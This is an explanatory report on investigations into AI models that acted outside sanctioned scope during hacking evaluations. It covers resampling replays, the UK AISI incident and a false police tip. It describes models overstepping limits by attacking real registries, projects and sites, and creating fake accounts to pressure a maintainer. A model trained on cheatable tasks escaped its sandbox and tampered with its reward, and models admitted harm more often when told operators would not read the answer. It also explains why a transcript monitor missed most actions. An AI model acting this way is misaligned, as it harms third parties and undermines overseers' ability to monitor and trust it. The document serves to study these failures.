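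### Searching the records

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs, relying on AI agents, and missed the transcripts containing the Opus 4.6 incident. It came across them only in August, while collecting material for METR.

The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again.

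The search found the four known cases again, which is a useful check, but four cases are a small test. A search that missed a third of incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time ((2/3)^4). Using Claude as the reviewer is another weakness, because Anthropic found when testing its monitors that Claude can be persuaded by another Claude model's excuses.

### Changing the evidence

The most informative method was resampling. Researchers cut off the record of a run just before an important decision, changed some of the evidence and let the model continue. In longer replays, another model simulated the internet's responses, so no real systems were at risk. The researchers repeated this many times and used a language model to count how often the behavior changed.

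Mythos 5 caused the most concern. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this objection, partly because the system clock showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. Later it tried to get money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an account. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

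Researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. They showed fresh copies of the model each response Mythos 5 had received during the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said that a system was real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions.

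That gap is suggestive, but it also has an innocent explanation. Mythos 5 had read instructions saying that there was no internet access, which gave it a reason to discount signs that a system was real. The copies hadn't read those instructions. Researchers had also asked the copies a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 had to raise the matter unprompted.

The replays are harder to explain as an innocent mistake. Researchers added signs that the registry was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as often as before. If it had attacked because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often.

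| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the registry was real | No clear change in behavior |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but 22% of replays looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | 90% stopped at once, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
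| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Stopping fell from 5.5% to 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Contact with the real system barely changed, from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Contact fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | Contact fell to 0% |

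Mythos 5 did change its behavior when harm was certain, which counts against the idea that it was happy to harm real people. Its failure was going ahead when harm was only likely. How it handled the scope reminders also suggests that its own recent activity could outweigh an instruction within a few turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found it in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

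Opus 4.7 failed differently, in that it usually said the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but it always conceded that it had none when they asked who had granted it. Telling this model what was off limits would have helped much more than making the target look real.

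Resampling also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account, which was that the internal research model had stopped. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would be more likely than not to stop within about 130 actions. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

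That model was much more willing to stop when researchers told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its exercise eight times, but the command did not work. So the pressure to continue came partly from the exercises, though the models still chose how to respond to it.

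### Questioning the model and reading its internal activity

Anthropic's researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it said they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. Sometimes it gave a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases it took back its estimate and said that the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back.

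It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27% versus 13%). This is worrying for anyone who hopes to learn a model's aims by asking it. But the answers varied a lot with the wording of the question, so a single figure from this method means little.

To avoid relying on the model's own account, researchers examined its internal activity with a tool that translates it into ordinary language. Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated for 234 of its actions. For 44 of those (19%), the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The model may have had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's output is sometimes false, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool wrongly indicates that an environment is real. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence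 and found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### Other models in the same situation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated exercises in which a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

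Anthropic presents this as progress, which it is compared with Mythos 5, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newer models. An unusually bad Mythos 5 explains these scores better than steady improvement does. Anthropic also says in its summary that Mythos 5 did worst in every replication, but in a separate test of whether models would try to leave their sandbox, its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 at 70% and Mythos 5 at 59%. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, which is better evidence of improvement.

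The percentages can't be used to predict how often any of this would happen in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behavior and nobody knows how often real tasks put a model under the same pressure. In every harmful run, the model also wrote that at least part of the scenario was fake, which was correct because everything was simulated. Attacking only fake companies would be harmless if a model could reliably distinguish them from real ones, but the original incidents had already shown that Mythos 5 could not.

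### Training a model to cheat

Anthropic suspected that part of the problem came from flawed training tasks, which a model can pass by cheating, or only by cheating. Its reviews had flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its production mix during the April freeze. To test this idea, it further trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real tasks that monitors or reviewers had identified as open to cheating.

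In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and external systems. It tampered with the program that set its reward, and gave advice on making biological weapons when it thought a grader wanted this. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Before the extra training, the same model did not behave nearly as badly. No production model, including Mythos 5, carried out the Hugging Face attack.

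The experiment compared a model before and after the extra training, so it is much stronger evidence of a cause than anything in the incident records. It shows that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to attack outsiders. It doesn't show that this happened to Mythos 5, which was trained on far fewer tasks that rewarded cheating, mixed in with many others. Anthropic also found that mild forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as Mythos 5's training went on. We would expect an increase if the rewards were steadily encouraging them.

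A second possible cause is that training mostly happens in simulations. In some tasks, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts, such as using a colleague's credit card without clear permission, by saying that the website was fake. It was correct, but a model that has nearly always been in a simulation may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

A third cause was Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The other skipped this training and had an added penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version because staff found it much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Later experiments suggested that adding more of the omitted training substantially reduces biased reasoning, and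 Anthropic now thinks leaving it out was a mistake.

This is one of the clearest examples in these cases of what a laboratory gains by neglecting alignment. Customers notice within an hour if a model gives up too easily or asks too many questions, but hardly any would see what it does in the thirtieth hour of an impossible task. Anthropic says it will no longer accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models, but the commercial pressure to accept it remains.

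### What safeguards would have caught

The classifiers that come with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Misuse prevention would have protected the victims by ending the test before Claude could misbehave. But Anthropic would have learned nothing about how Claude behaves during a long attack, and the misalignment would have remained.

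A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. But reading a model's reasoning is often the best way to catch bad intentions. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written down that it was causing harm.

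Anthropic paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks while it added safeguards. Outside testers must now state what is in and out of scope and confirm that an exercise can be solved. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false. These rules make future incidents easier to interpret, because a model's violation of an explicit instruction is harder to attribute to confusion.

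### The British institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Willison quotes its technical paper, which reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. The incident involved both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

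This time the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the institute had enabled it, as was then its standard practice, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. That rate, about one in five, isn't comparable with the six in 141,006 runs from Anthropic's first search, because Anthropic's runs covered many models and exercises, and the institute counted lesser actions as well as break-ins.

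Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* concluded that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but that testers can easily set them up to attack. The testers asked Mythos 5 to hack, but not to invent people and deceive a volunteer programmer. In 34 runs, it took no unsanctioned action. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported for security professionals that Anthropic considered the behavior severe. Anthropic had found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the four earlier incidents.

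The institute then ran its own version of the resampling experiment, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample even after 16 additions.

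The institute then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is too high when the model has been explicitly told not to attack. Anthropic had found that one unambiguous line was enough to keep Mythos 5 away from its original target. The results may differ because Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while the institute put its warning in a summary of earlier work.

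Five other models, including two of OpenAI's, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people, so the problem is not unique to Anthropic's training. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was taking an alignment test. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

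This awareness makes both good and bad behavior in tests harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves and says that it is in a simulation, its developer can argue that it would have behaved better in reality. If it behaves well, it may have done so because it recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misbehavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says the environment is fake, because Mythos 5 also said that real people were fake. Their argument is sound for models that have made that mistake, but it doesn't make good behavior in a test more convincing.

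### A false tip and the subpoenas

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

One case upset people far more than its practical effect would suggest. On 18 July Anthropic had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a false tip there. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before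 it reached detectives.

Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Their complaint is about Anthropic's conduct, and it holds whether or not Claude was misaligned. The tip is weak evidence of misalignment, because Anthropic chose to send Claude to live sites, and a model told to perform tasks on random webpages will sooner or later fill in a form that has real consequences.

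Later in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation had begun in the summer, so the Philadelphia case did not prompt it. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

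The commission's powers cover unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can investigate whether a company misled its customers about safety, but not whether a model is aligned. Its scrutiny could change how laboratories report incidents. Anthropic published its July account a week after starting its search and later retracted an important part of it. A company that expects regulators to examine every sentence might wait until it is sure. Its first account would then be more accurate, but outsiders would be warned later, and the Philadelphia police objected to delay.

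### Who checks Anthropic's conclusions

Anthropic has an interest in some of the answers, and it investigated its own models, chose which evidence to change and used its own language models to grade most of the results. Its admissions are the easiest part to believe, because it had little to gain from withdrawing a milder explanation or revealing that it had chosen a more usable model over a slightly better aligned one. Outside checking is more important for its conclusions that these behaviors are unlikely in ordinary use, that they aren't a new kind of misalignment and that newer models are better.

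The British institute's work supports the main diagnosis, but it isn't fully independent. The institute shared findings with Anthropic throughout. It was also investigating a failure of its own test, in which it had left internet access on, so it has some reason to emphasise the model's part in what followed. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read and judge the reasoning. Few people can repeat the replays, because that requires access to the model without its cyber safeguards.

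METR was supposed to provide the outside check. Its agreement with Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents. It also had wide access to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. By early December, METR had apparently not published its findings on the four incidents. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on OpenAI's agents about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, though they had looked at a much narrower set of questions.

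METR's other work on Anthropic shows how much an outside review depends on the terms of access and publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The evaluators had much better access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

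An investigation of the four incidents may face a similar conflict. The most useful evidence about why Mythos 5 behaved as it did is in the details of its training, which Anthropic has good commercial reasons to keep secret. The replays should be easier to report on, because the results can be published without revealing how Anthropic trained Claude. METR could choose its own changes to the evidence, grade the results with another company's model and publish how often Claude still attacks.
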